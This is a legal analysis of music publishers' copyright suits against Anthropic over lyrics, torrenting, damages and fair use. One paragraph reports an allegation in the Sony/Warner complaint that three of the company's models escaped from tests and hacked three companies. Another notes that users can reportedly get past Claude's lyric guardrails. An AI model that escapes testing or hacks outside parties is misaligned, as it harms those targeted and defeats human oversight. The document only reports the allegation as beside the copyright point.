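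Anthropic's best argument for a stay was that it would simplify the litigation, but this supported only a short pause. In its reply, the company described the delay as "mere months", because Judge Lee was due to hear summary judgment in *Concord I* on 15 July. Yet even its fallback request would have kept *Concord II* on hold through any appeal, which could take years. In *Landis*, the Supreme Court found that a stay went too far because it lasted beyond the trial court's decision in the test case and through the appeals.

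Anthropic also invoked the first-to-file rule, under which a court may pause a suit when a similar suit between similar parties is already under way. The publishers did not respond to this argument, so Anthropic said they had conceded it. But the rule, as Anthropic quoted it, applies when the earlier case is in "another district court". The two *Concord* cases were in the same court, and Judge Lee could already manage them together.

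She denied the motion in April, finding that such a long stay was more likely to delay the resolution of the related cases than to speed it up (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She did order a 90-day pause in all of them. Based on the arguments in the briefs, she was right to deny the motion. Anthropic had a good case for postponing the work on 20,000 songs until the summary judgment ruling, but it asked for much more. The publishers have also since dropped their claims in *Concord I* about infringement by Claude's users, so that case will no longer settle one of the questions Anthropic wanted to wait for.

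Anthropic could ask for a similar pause in the Sony/Warner suit, because *Landis* does not require the parties to be the same. Its request would be stronger than in March in one respect, because Judge Lee has now heard argument on summary judgment in *Concord I*, so a stay until she rules might be short. But Sony and Warner Chappell have no control over how the Universal group argues that case, and the Supreme Court said in *Landis* that a litigant should rarely have to stand aside while another settles the law for both. No judge has found that Sony and Warner Chappell delayed their torrenting claims, and *Concord I* cannot resolve those claims for them. A brief pause on their training claims would be much easier to justify than a pause of the whole suit.

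### The rule against splitting a claim

Anthropic would gain more from an argument that *Concord II* should not exist. A plaintiff generally has to bring everything that belongs to one claim in one suit. After a car crash, for example, the injured driver cannot sue the other driver once for the damaged car and again for a broken leg. This rule against claim splitting protects defendants from fighting the same dispute in several suits.

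The rule against claim splitting is closely related to claim preclusion, but a court can apply it before the first case has ended. The judge asks whether a final judgment in the first suit would bar the second. That depends mainly on whether the two suits arise from the same set of facts and whether the parties are the same, or so closely connected that the law treats them as the same.

The closest precedent is *Adams v. California Department of Health Services* (2007). The judge refused to let the plaintiff add claims to her first suit because she had asked too late, so she put them in a second suit against the same department. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the second suit, partly because she was trying to get around the refusal.

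The *Concord* cases are clearly similar, since the Universal group sued over torrenting in the same court less than four months after Judge Lee's refusal. The publishers cannot argue that the events came later, because the downloads took place before they filed *Concord I*. The two suits also have 145 songs in common. The added plaintiffs do not help the group much, since they are all affiliates of the original ones.

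The publishers can answer that downloading and uploading books from pirate sites are different acts from training a model on lyrics, and that most of the torrented songs were never in *Concord I*. Their position is even stronger on the models Anthropic released after they filed the first suit, because a plaintiff does not normally have to sue over conduct that has not yet happened.

Torrenting is therefore the part of *Concord II* most exposed to a claim-splitting argument, but Anthropic has repeatedly distinguished it from the claims in *Concord I*. In 2025, Anthropic called torrenting foreign to that case. In March 2026, it acknowledged that the torrenting claims involved a new way of acquiring data and a new theory of infringement, and three weeks later it told Judge Lee that the publishers could pursue them. Under judicial estoppel, a court can prevent a party that won by taking one position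 from later taking the opposite one. The publishers would have a strong argument for applying that rule here, though Anthropic would answer that it won in 2025 because the publishers were late.

Anthropic did not argue claim splitting in its stay motion, but in a footnote it reserved the right to argue preclusion once *Concord I* reached a final judgment. Music Business Worldwide also does not mention claim splitting in its account of the partial motion to dismiss that Anthropic filed in August 2026.

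Anthropic did use the earlier case to argue that Judge Lee should dismiss the output claim for good. "This lawsuit does not arrive on a blank slate," its lawyers wrote. They said the publishers had had years, and several versions of their complaint, to find one infringing output from the newer models and had not provided any. Judge Lee dismissed claims in November but let the publishers try again, Law360 reported.

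### Why the rule does not fit Sony and Warner Chappell

Claim splitting requires an earlier suit by the same plaintiff or someone with close legal ties to it. Sony and Warner Chappell had never sued Anthropic before. The eleven companies that joined *Concord II* were affiliates of the *Concord I* plaintiffs, but the Sony companies in the new complaint, such as EMI April Music and Colgems-EMI Music, belong to a competitor of Universal.

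Sharing Oppenheim + Zebrak with the Universal group does not change this. The Supreme Court faced a similar situation in *Taylor v. Sturgell* (2008). An aircraft enthusiast had sued the government for documents about a vintage plane and lost. His friend then sued for the same documents, using a lawyer who had worked on the first case. The lower courts barred the second suit because they held that the first man had in effect represented his friend. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning because people are normally entitled to their own day in court.

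A company can still be bound by someone else's case if it agreed to be, controlled that case, or is suing as a stand-in for the original party. To use one of these exceptions, Anthropic would need evidence, for example, that Sony or Warner Chappell had directed *Concord I* or that the Universal group was behind the new suit. No such evidence is public. A shared law firm might lead Anthropic to ask about control, but a firm can represent two clients without either controlling the other.

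Anthropic's objection to the Sony/Warner suit is therefore stronger as an argument about how to manage the cases than as a reason to dismiss one. Anthropic made that narrower argument in August 2026, after Round Hill sued, when it told the court that the publishers' cases concern "substantially the same conduct by the same defendant" and should go to one judge (Anthropic, 2026).

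## How far the legal claims overlap

Anthropic says the publishers' cases concern substantially the same conduct. This is accurate for *Concord II* and partly accurate for *Concord I*. The Sony/Warner complaint makes four legal claims. All four match claims in *Concord II* against the same defendants, but only two match claims in *Concord I*, because Judge Lee excluded torrenting from that case.

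The table shows the claims as they stood before her partial dismissal of *Concord II* on 4 November 2026.

| Claim | *Concord I* | *Concord II* | Sony/Warner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct infringement by torrenting | None | Anthropic, Amodei, Mann | Count I: Anthropic, Amodei, Mann |
| Contributory infringement by torrenting | None | Amodei, Mann (since April 2026) | Count II: Amodei, Mann |
| Direct infringement through training and outputs | Anthropic | Anthropic | Count III: Anthropic |
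| CMI removal | Anthropic | Anthropic | Count IV: Anthropic |
| Contributory infringement through Claude's users | Dropped by May 2026 | Dropped in April 2026 | None |
| Vicarious infringement through Claude's users | Dropped by May 2026 | Dropped later in 2026 | None |
| Claude models covered | Released before the amended complaint of April 2025 | Released since then, or still in training | All public models from March 2023 to July 2026, plus research and unreleased models |

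*Concord II* has moved closer to the new suit since it was first filed. The Universal group's original complaint, from January 2026, had five counts, two of them over infringement by Claude users. Concord Music Group's *First Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), filed on 6 April, replaced one of those two with a claim that Amodei and Mann had contributed to infringement by torrenting. The group later withdrew the other and amended its complaint again, according to AI Musicpreneur, a website about AI and the music business. Anthropic's motion to dismiss in August fits that account, since the company challenged the claims about outputs and CMI but none about users.

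BMG's case overlaps with these too, although BMG has sued only Anthropic. In its March 2026 complaint, BMG alleges that the company took text from public websites, torrented files from pirate libraries and uploaded copies to other people. Its lawyers cite *Bartz* and both *Concord* cases.

### The four counts

In count I, Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music accuse all three defendants of directly infringing copyright by downloading and uploading works via torrent. Mann ran the LibGen download and other employees ran the PiLiMi one, so the publishers have to argue that Amodei infringed directly by telling others to torrent the works.

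Count II, for contributory infringement, fits Amodei's alleged role better because the publishers say he approved and directed both downloads. Under this count, they accuse Mann only of directing the colleagues who torrented PiLiMi, since contributory infringement requires someone else to infringe and he allegedly downloaded LibGen himself.

Count III is against Anthropic alone and covers nearly everything else. The publishers list seven kinds of infringement:

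- scraping lyrics from licensed websites and elsewhere online;
- downloading datasets that other people had compiled;
- scanning printed books;
- training public and non-public models;
- producing exact or nearly exact lyrics in Claude's answers;
- producing new lyrics that compete with the publishers' songs;
- producing altered versions of their lyrics, including some in the style of their songwriters.

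The Universal group alleged most of this conduct too, but named only training and outputs in the equivalent count of its original complaint. Sony and Warner Chappell's longer list may help them, because Judge Alsup considered each use of the books separately in *Bartz*. A court that did the same could find that training was fair use and still hold Anthropic liable for how it got the lyrics.

Lyrics that merely compete with a song do not really belong on the list. Copyright gives an owner control over copies and adaptations, and a new lyric that borrows no protected wording is neither. Competition matters more as evidence against fair use, because judges consider harm to the market. The Universal group treats competition mainly as a harm.

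In count IV, the publishers accuse Anthropic of removing copyright management information (CMI) and of distributing copies it knew were missing CMI. They must also show that Anthropic knew, or had reason to know, that this would enable or conceal infringement. A company that deleted copyright notices for an unrelated reason would therefore not necessarily be liable.

Counts I and II cover only the songs in Exhibit A, the list drawn from the torrented books, while counts III and IV cover the much longer Exhibit B. The publishers therefore have no torrenting claim for a song that appears only in Exhibit B unless they later add it to Exhibit A. The Universal group divided its songs the same way.

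### The facts both groups allege

The two groups give nearly the same account of the torrenting. They say that about a month before the PiLiMi download, Anthropic engineers compared PiLiMi's seven million books with the five million the company already had from LibGen, and later took only the two million that were missing. Anthropic kept the files as full-text digital books and intended to store them "forever", whether or not it used them for training.

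Both groups identified their songs from the pirate libraries' catalogues, which list titles, authors and book numbers. The catalogues show which books Anthropic obtained but not how many copies its computers uploaded. Both groups say others probably shared each work thousands of times, an estimate based on how BitTorrent generally works.

They also name the same two datasets as sources of lyrics for training. Common Crawl is a large public archive of web pages, including pages from licensed lyric sites. The Pile contains the pirated books of Books3 and the captions of 173,651 YouTube videos, including official music and lyric videos. According to Concord Music Group, Anthropic staff wrote an internal memo that marked Books3 with a plus sign for "high quality" and a minus sign for "legal status".

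Both complaints list some of the same songbooks. The Universal group lists *VH1's 100 Greatest Songs of Rock & Roll* among the torrented books because it contains "All Along the Watchtower". Sony and Warner Chappell list a book of that title in Books3 because it contains "Maggie May". They treat Books3 as a dataset download under count III, so it falls outside the two torrenting counts even though its books were pirated.

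The CMI claims depend on the same conversations among Anthropic staff. In May and June 2021, Mann and another founder, Jared Kaplan, compared programs that extract the main text from web pages. They disliked one called jusText because it left too much "useless junk". In a test on a page with a 2019 copyright notice, jusText kept the notice and another program, Newspaper, removed it. Staff called Newspaper "a significant improvement", and both groups say Anthropic chose it for that reason.

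These messages are good evidence that Anthropic knew its software removed copyright notices, but weaker evidence that it wanted to hide infringement, because a web page's footer also contains menus and other text that is useless for training a language model. The publishers argue that Anthropic removed the notices so that Claude would not display them beside lyrics, where users and copyright owners could see them. That is plausible, but that motive does not appear in the messages they quote.

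Both groups allege that Claude gives users the words of existing songs, sometimes even when they ask only for a new one. They trace this partly to finetuning, in which people rate a model's answers to shape its behaviour. Anthropic hired workers to chat with its models and suggested tasks that involved songs. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music describe one exchange in which a model gave the lyrics to Leonard Cohen's "Hallelujah" and the reviewer preferred that answer to one with the wrong words. The exchange is better evidence that the training rewarded accurate lyrics than that Claude still produces them, because Anthropic has since added guardrails meant to block such answers. Both groups say users can get around them.

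### Evidence from the earlier cases

When Sony and Warner Chappell sued, they had obtained no evidence from Anthropic through the court, but they could quote what other plaintiffs had obtained. Most of their torrenting evidence comes from *Bartz*, including messages, memos and Mann's sworn testimony. One message concerns a program Mann wrote, which he called "a cute little libgen babysitter", to pause the LibGen download if his disk filled up. The message supports the claim that he ran the download himself.

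The CMI evidence comes from *Concord I*, as do the most specific examples of Claude's outputs. The publishers say that filings in that case show Claude giving users the exact lyrics of songs they partly own, including "Uptown Funk", "Redbone" and "We Belong Together". They can use evidence from the Universal group's case because different publishers own shares of the same songs. But *Concord I* concerns Claude models released before April 2025, so those outputs are weak evidence of whether newer models still reproduce lyrics. The publishers expect to find examples from the newer models in Anthropic's records.

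Sony and Warner Chappell use Mann's admission in *Concord II* that Amodei approved the LibGen download. Mann made the admission in his answer, the document in which a defendant admits or denies each paragraph of a complaint. Such an admission normally settles a fact against that defendant in the same case. In another case it is only evidence, which Mann could try to explain but would struggle to deny. Amodei did not make the admission and can still dispute it.

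Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music also allege a larger role for Amodei than the Universal group did. In April, Concord Music Group alleged that Anthropic's policy required senior leadership, including Amodei and Kaplan, to approve new datasets. Sony and Warner Chappell allege that the policy required Amodei's own express approval, which would support their claim in count II that the downloads would not have happened without him.

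Sony and Warner Chappell share a law firm, Oppenheim + Zebrak, with the Universal group. That makes this borrowing easier, but any firm could have read and quoted the public filings. Courts usually restrict confidential documents to the case in which a party handed them over, so Sony and Warner Chappell would need Anthropic's agreement or a court order to use the rest of the *Concord* evidence.

### What Sony and Warner Chappell added

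The Universal group alleged book scanning before Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music did. Sony and Warner Chappell say that Anthropic bought millions of second-hand books, scanned them and destroyed the paper copies. Fortune reported that the plan, known as Project Panama, caused a public backlash in August 2026. The Universal group had alleged in January that Anthropic was buying and scanning books, including songbooks, and in April it added that a company memo listed "music" among the scanned books.

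Sony and Warner Chappell add the destruction of the books and a 2024 planning document in which staff wrote, "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this." They also list scanning separately in count III. The secrecy may help them show that Anthropic expected objections, but it does not make the scanning illegal, and Alsup held in *Bartz* that scanning purchased books was fair use.

Sony and Warner Chappell list more models than the Universal group did, partly because the group had split its training claims between two suits. Sony and Warner Chappell cover the whole period in one complaint and name 16 models, from Claude 1 to Claude Opus 5. Four came out after the Universal group's April complaint: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. These may also fall within *Concord II*, because the group included any model that Anthropic was then training but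 had not released.

Sony and Warner Chappell also allege that Anthropic makes a new copy of their lyrics whenever its staff assemble a "data mix", or selection of training text, for an internal research experiment. If a court accepted that, Anthropic could be liable for copies that never contributed directly to a product. The Universal group's complaint covers other uses of its lyrics in general terms but gives no comparable account of these experiments.

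The most important new allegation concerns synthetic data, which is text generated by one AI model and used to train another. Anthropic denies training any commercial Claude model on the books from LibGen and PiLiMi. The Universal group replied in April that downloading and keeping the books was infringement anyway. Sony and Warner Chappell instead allege that the pirated books reached commercial models indirectly. They say Anthropic trained a non-commercial model on text from the pirate libraries, used its output to train at least one commercial Claude model, and used a non-commercial model of this kind to give feedback on a commercial model's answers.

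Public documents support parts of this account. According to the publishers, Anthropic said in *Bartz* that it had used the pirated collections in one non-commercial research model. Anthropic has also disclosed that it trained recent Claude models on synthetic data. Neither statement shows that the synthetic data came from that research model. The publishers cite no document for that link, though they may find one when Anthropic has to hand over its records.

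Proving the link would undermine any argument that the pirated books were used only in a research project and never benefited Anthropic's products, but it would not automatically prove another infringement of each song. A model trained on a songbook could write millions of words without repeating any of its lyrics, and training a second model on those words would not copy the songbook. The publishers would have to show that the synthetic text contained protected lyrics, or use the allegation mainly to show how Anthropic profited from the piracy.

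The complaint also includes allegations that do little to support any of the four counts. For example, Sony and Warner Chappell say that Anthropic abandoned a safety commitment and that three of its models escaped from tests and hacked three companies. These allegations may damage Anthropic's reputation, but they have nothing to do with whether it copied lyrics.

*Concord II* is broader in one respect, because the Universal group alleges that the defendants probably torrented films and music recordings as well as books, since people commonly trade such files on BitTorrent. The group gives no direct evidence for this, and Sony and Warner Chappell did not repeat the allegation.

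### Why the claims about Claude's users disappeared

The Universal group once argued that Anthropic was responsible for infringement by Claude's users as well as its own. In the *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Judge Lee described the *Concord I* claims as direct infringement, secondary infringement and CMI removal. Secondary infringement means responsibility for someone else's infringement, whether contributory or vicarious.

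In March 2025 Judge Lee dismissed those claims because it was not enough to allege that unidentified users might ask Claude for lyrics, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). The publishers amended their complaint, and Anthropic again asked her to dismiss the claims, but she refused that October. By then the publishers had plausibly alleged that Anthropic knew people were using Claude to create song lyrics, as Law360's *Music Publishers Can Pursue Copyright Suit Against Anthropic* (2025) reports.

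The Supreme Court then held in *Cox v. Sony* that contributory infringement requires intent, not just knowledge of what other people are doing. Music companies had sued Cox Communications, an internet provider, because it kept serving customers it knew were sharing pirated songs, and the court ruled unanimously for Cox. The lead plaintiff was Sony Music Entertainment, a sister company of Sony Music Publishing.

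This ruling may well explain why the contributory claims about users ended. In *Concord I*, Judge Lee had relied on what Anthropic knew. In the original *Concord II* complaint, the Universal group argued that Anthropic knew of specific infringing answers and failed to take simple steps to prevent them. The group also accused Anthropic of promoting Claude for infringement, which could have satisfied the new test. But the group itself said that Anthropic had expanded its guardrails after *Concord I* began, which makes it hard to argue that Anthropic wanted users to get lyrics, even if the guardrails worked badly.

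*Cox* explains less about the vicarious claims, which require neither knowledge nor intent and depend on whether Anthropic could control its users' infringement and profited directly from it. AI Musicpreneur nevertheless attributes the withdrawal in *Concord II* to *Cox*, and the decision may have made the publishers more cautious about secondary claims in general. The publishers had another reason to simplify *Concord I*. Their summary judgment motion treats Anthropic itself as the infringer when Claude outputs lyrics, whereas a claim over users would have required them to prove that particular users had infringed.

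The decision also helps explain the new contributory claim against the founders. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *After Supreme Court’s decision in Cox Communications, Concord Music changes its claim* (2026) says the Universal group probably switched targets to focus on Amodei and Mann's intent. Intent is much easier to allege against an executive who approved a particular download than against a company whose customers ask for lyrics. Sony and Warner Chappell use similar language in count II, alleging that the founders "expressly directed, approved, controlled, and intentionally induced" the torrenting. Inducing someone to infringe is an established way to show intent.

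*Cox* was only one reason for the change. In January, before it rewrote the claim, the Universal group had already accused both founders of directing the torrenting. By April it could also use newly unsealed *Bartz* documents, which included more of the founders' own words. The publishers probably emphasized intent because of *Cox*, and they thought they could prove it because of the *Bartz* evidence.

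Sony and Warner Chappell sued after *Cox* and did not claim that Anthropic is liable for infringement by Claude's users. This makes their case simpler, but if a court agrees with Anthropic that the user, not the company, causes Claude to reproduce a lyric, their complaint has no other claim that would make Anthropic responsible for what the user did.

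## Songs with several owners and how damages are counted

A song can have several owners, and more than one of them may sue over it. "Uptown Funk", for example, credits Mark Ronson, Bruno Mars and several other writers. Each writer can sign with a different publisher, which then controls only that writer's share. This is why the Universal group, Sony and Warner Chappell all say they control their songs "in whole or in part".

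A part-owner of a song can sue without the other owners. Soocher (2014) reports a federal appeals court ruling that allowed this, and *Sharing the Stage* (Greenberg and Ganir, 2025) describes a similar California ruling over Miley Cyrus's "Flowers". The same song can therefore appear in more than one of the suits against Anthropic. If Anthropic loses, the courts will have to decide whether it pays for that song once or several times.

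### Songs that appear in more than one suit

"Eye of the Tiger" is one such song. Concord Music Group and its co-plaintiffs list it among the 714 songs they say the defendants torrented. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music name it in the first paragraph of their complaint, among the songs they say Anthropic took to build Claude. They do not say there whether Anthropic took it from a torrented book, so the two suits may concern different copies.

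Sony and Warner Chappell also name six part-owned songs that appear in the Claude outputs filed in *Concord I*: "Uptown Funk", "Redbone", "Stay", "Scars to Your Beautiful", "California Gurls" and "We Belong Together". The Universal group had little reason to file outputs for songs outside its case, so all six are probably among its 499 songs.

"California Gurls" is the clearest case of overlap. The Universal group also lists it among the torrented songs in *Concord II*, so it is in two of the suits and probably all three.

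These examples show that the song lists overlap, but not by how much. Measuring the overlap would require comparing the lists song by song and checking the writers, since unrelated songs can share a title, such as "Stay". The overlap is probably greatest among recent pop hits, which tend to have more writers than older songs.

### The range for each song

A copyright owner who wins can ask for its actual losses plus the infringer's profits. At any time before final judgment, it can instead choose statutory damages, which require no proof of loss. Section 504(c) in the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* (2025) sets these at $750 to $30,000 for each work. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the owner proves the infringement was wilful, and the minimum falls to $200 if the infringer proves it had no reason to know it was infringing.

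| Songs | At $750 each | At $30,000 each | At $150,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Concord I*: 499 | $374,250 | $15 million | $75 million |
| *Concord II*, torrenting: 714 | $535,500 | $21 million | $107 million |
| *Concord II*, training and outputs: 20,517 | $15.4 million | $616 million | $3.08 billion |
| Sony/Warner, if it covers 20,000 | $15 million | $600 million | $3 billion |

The right-hand column shows maximum damages, not forecasts. The Sony/Warner row is only an illustration, because "tens of thousands" is not an exact count and the real number could be much higher. The two *Concord II* rows overlap, so the maximum for that suit's 20,662 different songs is about $3.1 billion.

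Either side can insist that a jury set the amount within these limits, and two juries could easily award different amounts for the same song. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *17.37 Copyright—Damages—Statutory Damages*, jurors may consider the owner's lost revenue, the infringer's profits, whether the infringement was intentional, and the need to punish and deter.

The publishers' best evidence of wilfulness is about torrenting, where Anthropic's own staff described LibGen as a "blatant violation of copyright". But they have identified only hundreds of torrented songs so far. Most of the $3 billion comes from training, and Anthropic can point out that a federal judge has held that training on books is fair use. Even if Judge Lee disagreed about lyrics, a jury might hesitate to call the company's view reckless. An award near the maximum for every song is therefore unlikely.

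Some songs may not qualify for statutory damages. The owner must normally have registered the copyright before the infringement began, or within three months of first publishing the work. Both groups say they have registered every song on their lists, but a registration made just before suing would not be enough. Anthropic has good reason to check the dates, especially for songs that were new when it first copied them.

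Suing Amodei and Mann as well as Anthropic should not multiply the awards. Defendants who are jointly liable for infringing a work owe one award between them, and the Ninth Circuit applies this rule even if only one defendant shares liability with all the others, as Anthropic probably would. Suing the founders mainly adds people who could have to pay.

CMI damages come on top of these sums. Section 1203 allows $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation, rather than for each work. If Anthropic committed one violation for each of 20,000 songs, the total would be between $50 million and $500 million. These figures are even less certain than the copyright figures because the law does not define a violation for this purpose. If Anthropic removed the notice from the same lyric on ten websites, the publishers could argue for ten violations, and Anthropic could argue for one because it ran a single cleaning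 process.

### Whether a songbook counts as one work

Section 504(c) also treats all the parts of a compilation as one work. Anthropic could use this rule against the torrenting claims by arguing that it took songbooks, not individual songs. If a court counted 300 books instead of 714 songs, the maximum statutory damages for the Universal group's torrenting claims would fall from $107 million to $45 million.

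Counting albums instead of songs can drastically reduce the maximum damages. The publisher Reservoir Media Management sued a music distributor over 28 compositions recorded by the singer Aaliyah and asked for up to $4.2 million. Woods (2015), in *Reservoir Media Management Inc. v. Craze Productions et al*, found the distributor liable but pointed out that all 28 songs had apparently come out on two albums. If each album counted as one work, the maximum would be $300,000. The judge left that issue for trial.

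He was following the federal appeals court in New York, which looks at whether the copyright owner issued the works separately or as a unit. The same court has treated compilations made by the infringer differently. In a decision published by FindLaw, it allowed thirteen awards for thirteen songs that the defendants had put on seven unauthorised CDs. That ruling does not help the music publishers much, because the torrented songbooks were pirated copies of books the publishers had licensed.

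The publishers have a better argument in California. The Ninth Circuit asks whether the parts of a compilation "lived their own copyright lives", which depends on how the owner created and licensed them, why the infringer chose them, and whether each has independent economic value. It applied this test to photographs on the property website Zillow and counted them separately. Publishers license songs one at a time, and a lyric website can earn money from a single song. Anthropic's best reply is that it downloaded whole books without choosing any song in them, but on these factors together the songs look more like separate works.

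The dispute would matter most if Anthropic won on training and had to pay only for torrenting. If training on lyrics infringes too, the publishers can claim an award for many of the same songs because Anthropic also copied them from web pages, where each song appeared on its own.

### One song in two suits

The statute allows one award per work "for all infringements involved in the action". If Anthropic torrented "California Gurls", trained five models on it and displayed it to a thousand users, the jury in a single suit would still make one award for the song. In a 1976 report reprinted in the U.S. Code, a House committee explained that several owners in one suit share that award.

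The phrase "the action" is hard to apply when the owners sue separately. Read literally, it limits the awards within each lawsuit but not across several. On that reading, the Universal group could collect up to $150,000 for "California Gurls", and Sony and Warner Chappell could collect up to $150,000 more.

A New York judge rejected that result in *Kamakazi Music v. Robbins Music* (1982), a dispute over songs by Barry Manilow. Three owners sued the same infringer, and the infringer forced one of them into arbitration. After the arbitrator awarded that owner statutory damages, the infringer argued that the other two could get nothing. The judge let them continue, but only if the infringer's total liability stayed within the statutory maximum.

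In *Capitol Records, Inc. v. MP3Tunes, LLC* (2014), Judge Pauley endorsed the same limit. He held that the separate owners of a composition and its recording had to share one award because the infringer had exploited only the recording. He disagreed with an earlier New York ruling that had allowed two awards when the owners were different. He reasoned that this approach would let a company that owned both rights increase its damages by transferring one and taking a share of the proceeds. Judge Lohier, writing for the appeals court in 2016, upheld the single award.

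The limit has less support than these cases might suggest. Pauley's remark about separate suits was not necessary to his decision, because the owners before him had sued together. Woods discussed *Kamakazi* a year later and declined to say whether it was right. None of these New York decisions binds a judge in California, and the Ninth Circuit's commentary on its model instruction does not discuss co-owners who sue separately.

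Suppose that the Universal group and the Sony/Warner side each own half of "California Gurls", that both prove wilful torrenting, and that each jury values the infringement at $100,000. If the Universal group's case finishes first, the possible results are:

| How the court counts | Universal group gets | Sony/Warner side gets | Anthropic pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate award in each suit | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
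| Separate suits with one shared maximum, as in *Kamakazi* | $100,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| One suit with one award, split by ownership | $50,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |

Because a song's owners share one maximum, the first owner to win could take most or all of the available money, even if it held only a small share of the song. A court could avoid this by telling each jury to award only the plaintiff's share, but the statute does not set out a way to do that.

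For torrenting, the shared maximum is still more sensible than two full awards. Both suits concern the same downloads, and the harm to "California Gurls" is the same whether its owners sue together or separately. The argument for two awards is stronger if the suits concern different infringements. *Concord I* covers only older Claude models, so an award there should not let Anthropic use the same song in every later model without paying again.

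The owners might also choose different kinds of damages. In the Aaliyah case, the company that owned the recordings had already won a judgment of nearly $8.7 million in state court. Woods asked whether this recovery, which he considered equivalent to actual damages, prevented Reservoir from claiming statutory damages over the same songs, and found no case that answered the question. Anthropic could raise the same question if the Universal group chose profits for a jointly owned song and Sony and Warner Chappell chose a statutory award.

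### How joining owners or suits could change the total

Section 501(b) of the Copyright Act lets a judge deal with co-owners before trial. She can require the plaintiff to notify anyone who claims an interest in the copyright, and must do so if the decision is likely to affect that person's interest. She can also order a co-owner to join the case. If the judge in *Concord II* ordered Sony and Warner Chappell to join for "California Gurls", there would be one action and one award for that song.

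This works well for a dispute over a few songs, but much less well for tens of thousands. The judge would need to know who owned each one. Sony and Warner Chappell would also litigate their jointly owned songs in one case and the rest in another, which would undo some of the benefit of joining them.

Consolidating the suits could also reduce the total, but not automatically. The Supreme Court held in *Hall v. Hall* (2018) that consolidated cases normally keep their separate identities. Publishers whose cases went to trial together could therefore argue that each case was still its own "action" with its own awards. Anthropic would answer that Congress did not want damages to increase with the number of owners. A single complaint on behalf of all the publishers would remove most of the doubt.

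Counting the 145 songs shared by the two *Concord* suits once instead of twice would lower their combined maximum damages by only $21.75 million, less than 1 per cent. The possible saving in the Sony/Warner suit depends on how many of its songs are also in the Universal group's cases. Every 1,000 shared songs would lower the maximum by $150 million and the minimum by $750,000. Joining the suits would save Anthropic nothing on songs that only one side owns, because each would still be a separate work.

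## What rulings in the earlier cases mean for Sony and Warner Chappell

Most of the money at stake in the Sony/Warner suit depends on whether Anthropic infringed copyright by training Claude on lyrics. Judge Lee will probably decide that first in *Concord I*, where Sony and Warner Chappell have no say. She has already ruled on narrower points in both *Concord* cases, and several of those rulings affect claims that Sony and Warner Chappell also make.

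### The fair use motions in *Concord I*

In March 2025, Judge Lee refused the Universal group a preliminary injunction. Sookman (2025), in *AI copyright litigation recent legal developments*, quotes her as calling it "an open question" whether training on copyrighted material is infringement or fair use. She would not issue an injunction to protect licensing rights that "have not yet been established". She also found the proposed order too broad, according to Loeb & Loeb.

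The group had already got part of what it wanted by agreement. Music Business Worldwide reports that in January 2025 the court approved a deal that requires Anthropic to maintain guardrails against reproducing copyrighted lyrics. Sony and Warner Chappell did not sign that deal and probably could not enforce it, though the guardrails may protect their lyrics too.

A year later, both sides asked Judge Lee to decide fair use. In Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), the publishers say Claude gave their investigators exact or nearly exact lyrics to all 499 songs when asked. They say it also reproduced lyrics in response to dozens of less direct prompts.

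The publishers argue that Anthropic trained Claude on lyrics so that Claude could answer such requests. That purpose matters because of *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), a dispute over a magazine's use of Warhol's portrait of the singer Prince. The Supreme Court ruled for the photographer whose picture Warhol had worked from, because the portrait and the photograph served much the same purpose in a magazine. The publishers say Claude and lyric websites also share a purpose, because people visit those sites to get the words of a song and Claude gave them the same words.

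The music publishers' other main argument is that songs with AI-written lyrics dilute the market. Streaming services divide a fixed pool of money according to how often people play each song, so every stream of such a song leaves less for everyone else. Judge Vince Chhabria endorsed this theory in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by authors that Meta won in 2025, and said copyright owners would often win such cases because of it. The publishers say they have the evidence of dilution that those authors lacked. They also say they license songs for AI training to companies such as Udio and Klay Vision.

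Sony and Warner Chappell also have to answer *Bartz*, in which Judge Alsup held that training on books was fair use. They rely on his caveat that if Claude had given users exact copies or infringing imitations of the authors' books, "this would be a different case". They also argue that he misapplied *Warhol* by ignoring how commercial the training was, and by considering how Anthropic used text in general instead of how it used the plaintiffs' works.

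Anthropic disagrees with this narrow focus on lyrics. In its April 2026 motion, the company said it had trained Claude on lyrics along with billions of other copyrighted works, and that it had collected the lyrics as part of text from the web, according to PayAuthors. Anthropic argued that the training taught Claude to "reason, explain, code and create" (quoted in Complete Music Update, 2026). In its September reply, the company argued that *Warhol* requires a judge to consider training separately from anything Claude later produces, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026).

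Both sides therefore rely on *Warhol* but describe the use differently. Anthropic's purpose was very different from a songwriter's if it used the lyrics to build a general-purpose model, but close to a songwriter's if it used them to teach Claude to supply lyrics.

The publishers say there is no evidence that their lyrics helped Claude write code or solve equations. But if Anthropic collected the lyrics along with everything else on the web, it is hard to show that Anthropic wanted them for any special purpose. The publishers' description fits finetuning better, since finetuning included tasks about songs. Judge Lee could treat pretraining and finetuning differently.

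Anthropic argues that the person who prompts Claude makes any copy that appears in its output. In the Ninth Circuit, a company infringes directly only if its own conduct is the immediate cause of the copying, so running a system that other people use to copy is not enough. Anthropic adds that the publishers' agents prompted many of the outputs in evidence. The publishers respond that Anthropic chose the training text and built the model, and they cite decisions in which supplying a work to the copyright owner's investigator counted as infringement.

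Anthropic's argument is plausible when a user asks for the words of a particular song. It is much weaker when a user asks for a new song and gets an existing one, because that user never chose to copy anything. The publishers say this happened repeatedly.

According to Anthropic's motion, Universal told investors in March 2026 that it saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue". The publishers will have to explain that statement when they argue market harm. Anthropic also denies that they can count lost fees for training licences as harm. Counting those fees is circular if a court simply assumes that Anthropic needed a licence, because fair use requires no payment.

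Sony and Warner Chappell could do better on this factor. They did not make Universal's remark to investors, and they can offer their own evidence about sales and licences. Judge Lee's view of what counts as the relevant use would be harder for them to overcome, because their training claim is also against Anthropic and concerns lyrics.

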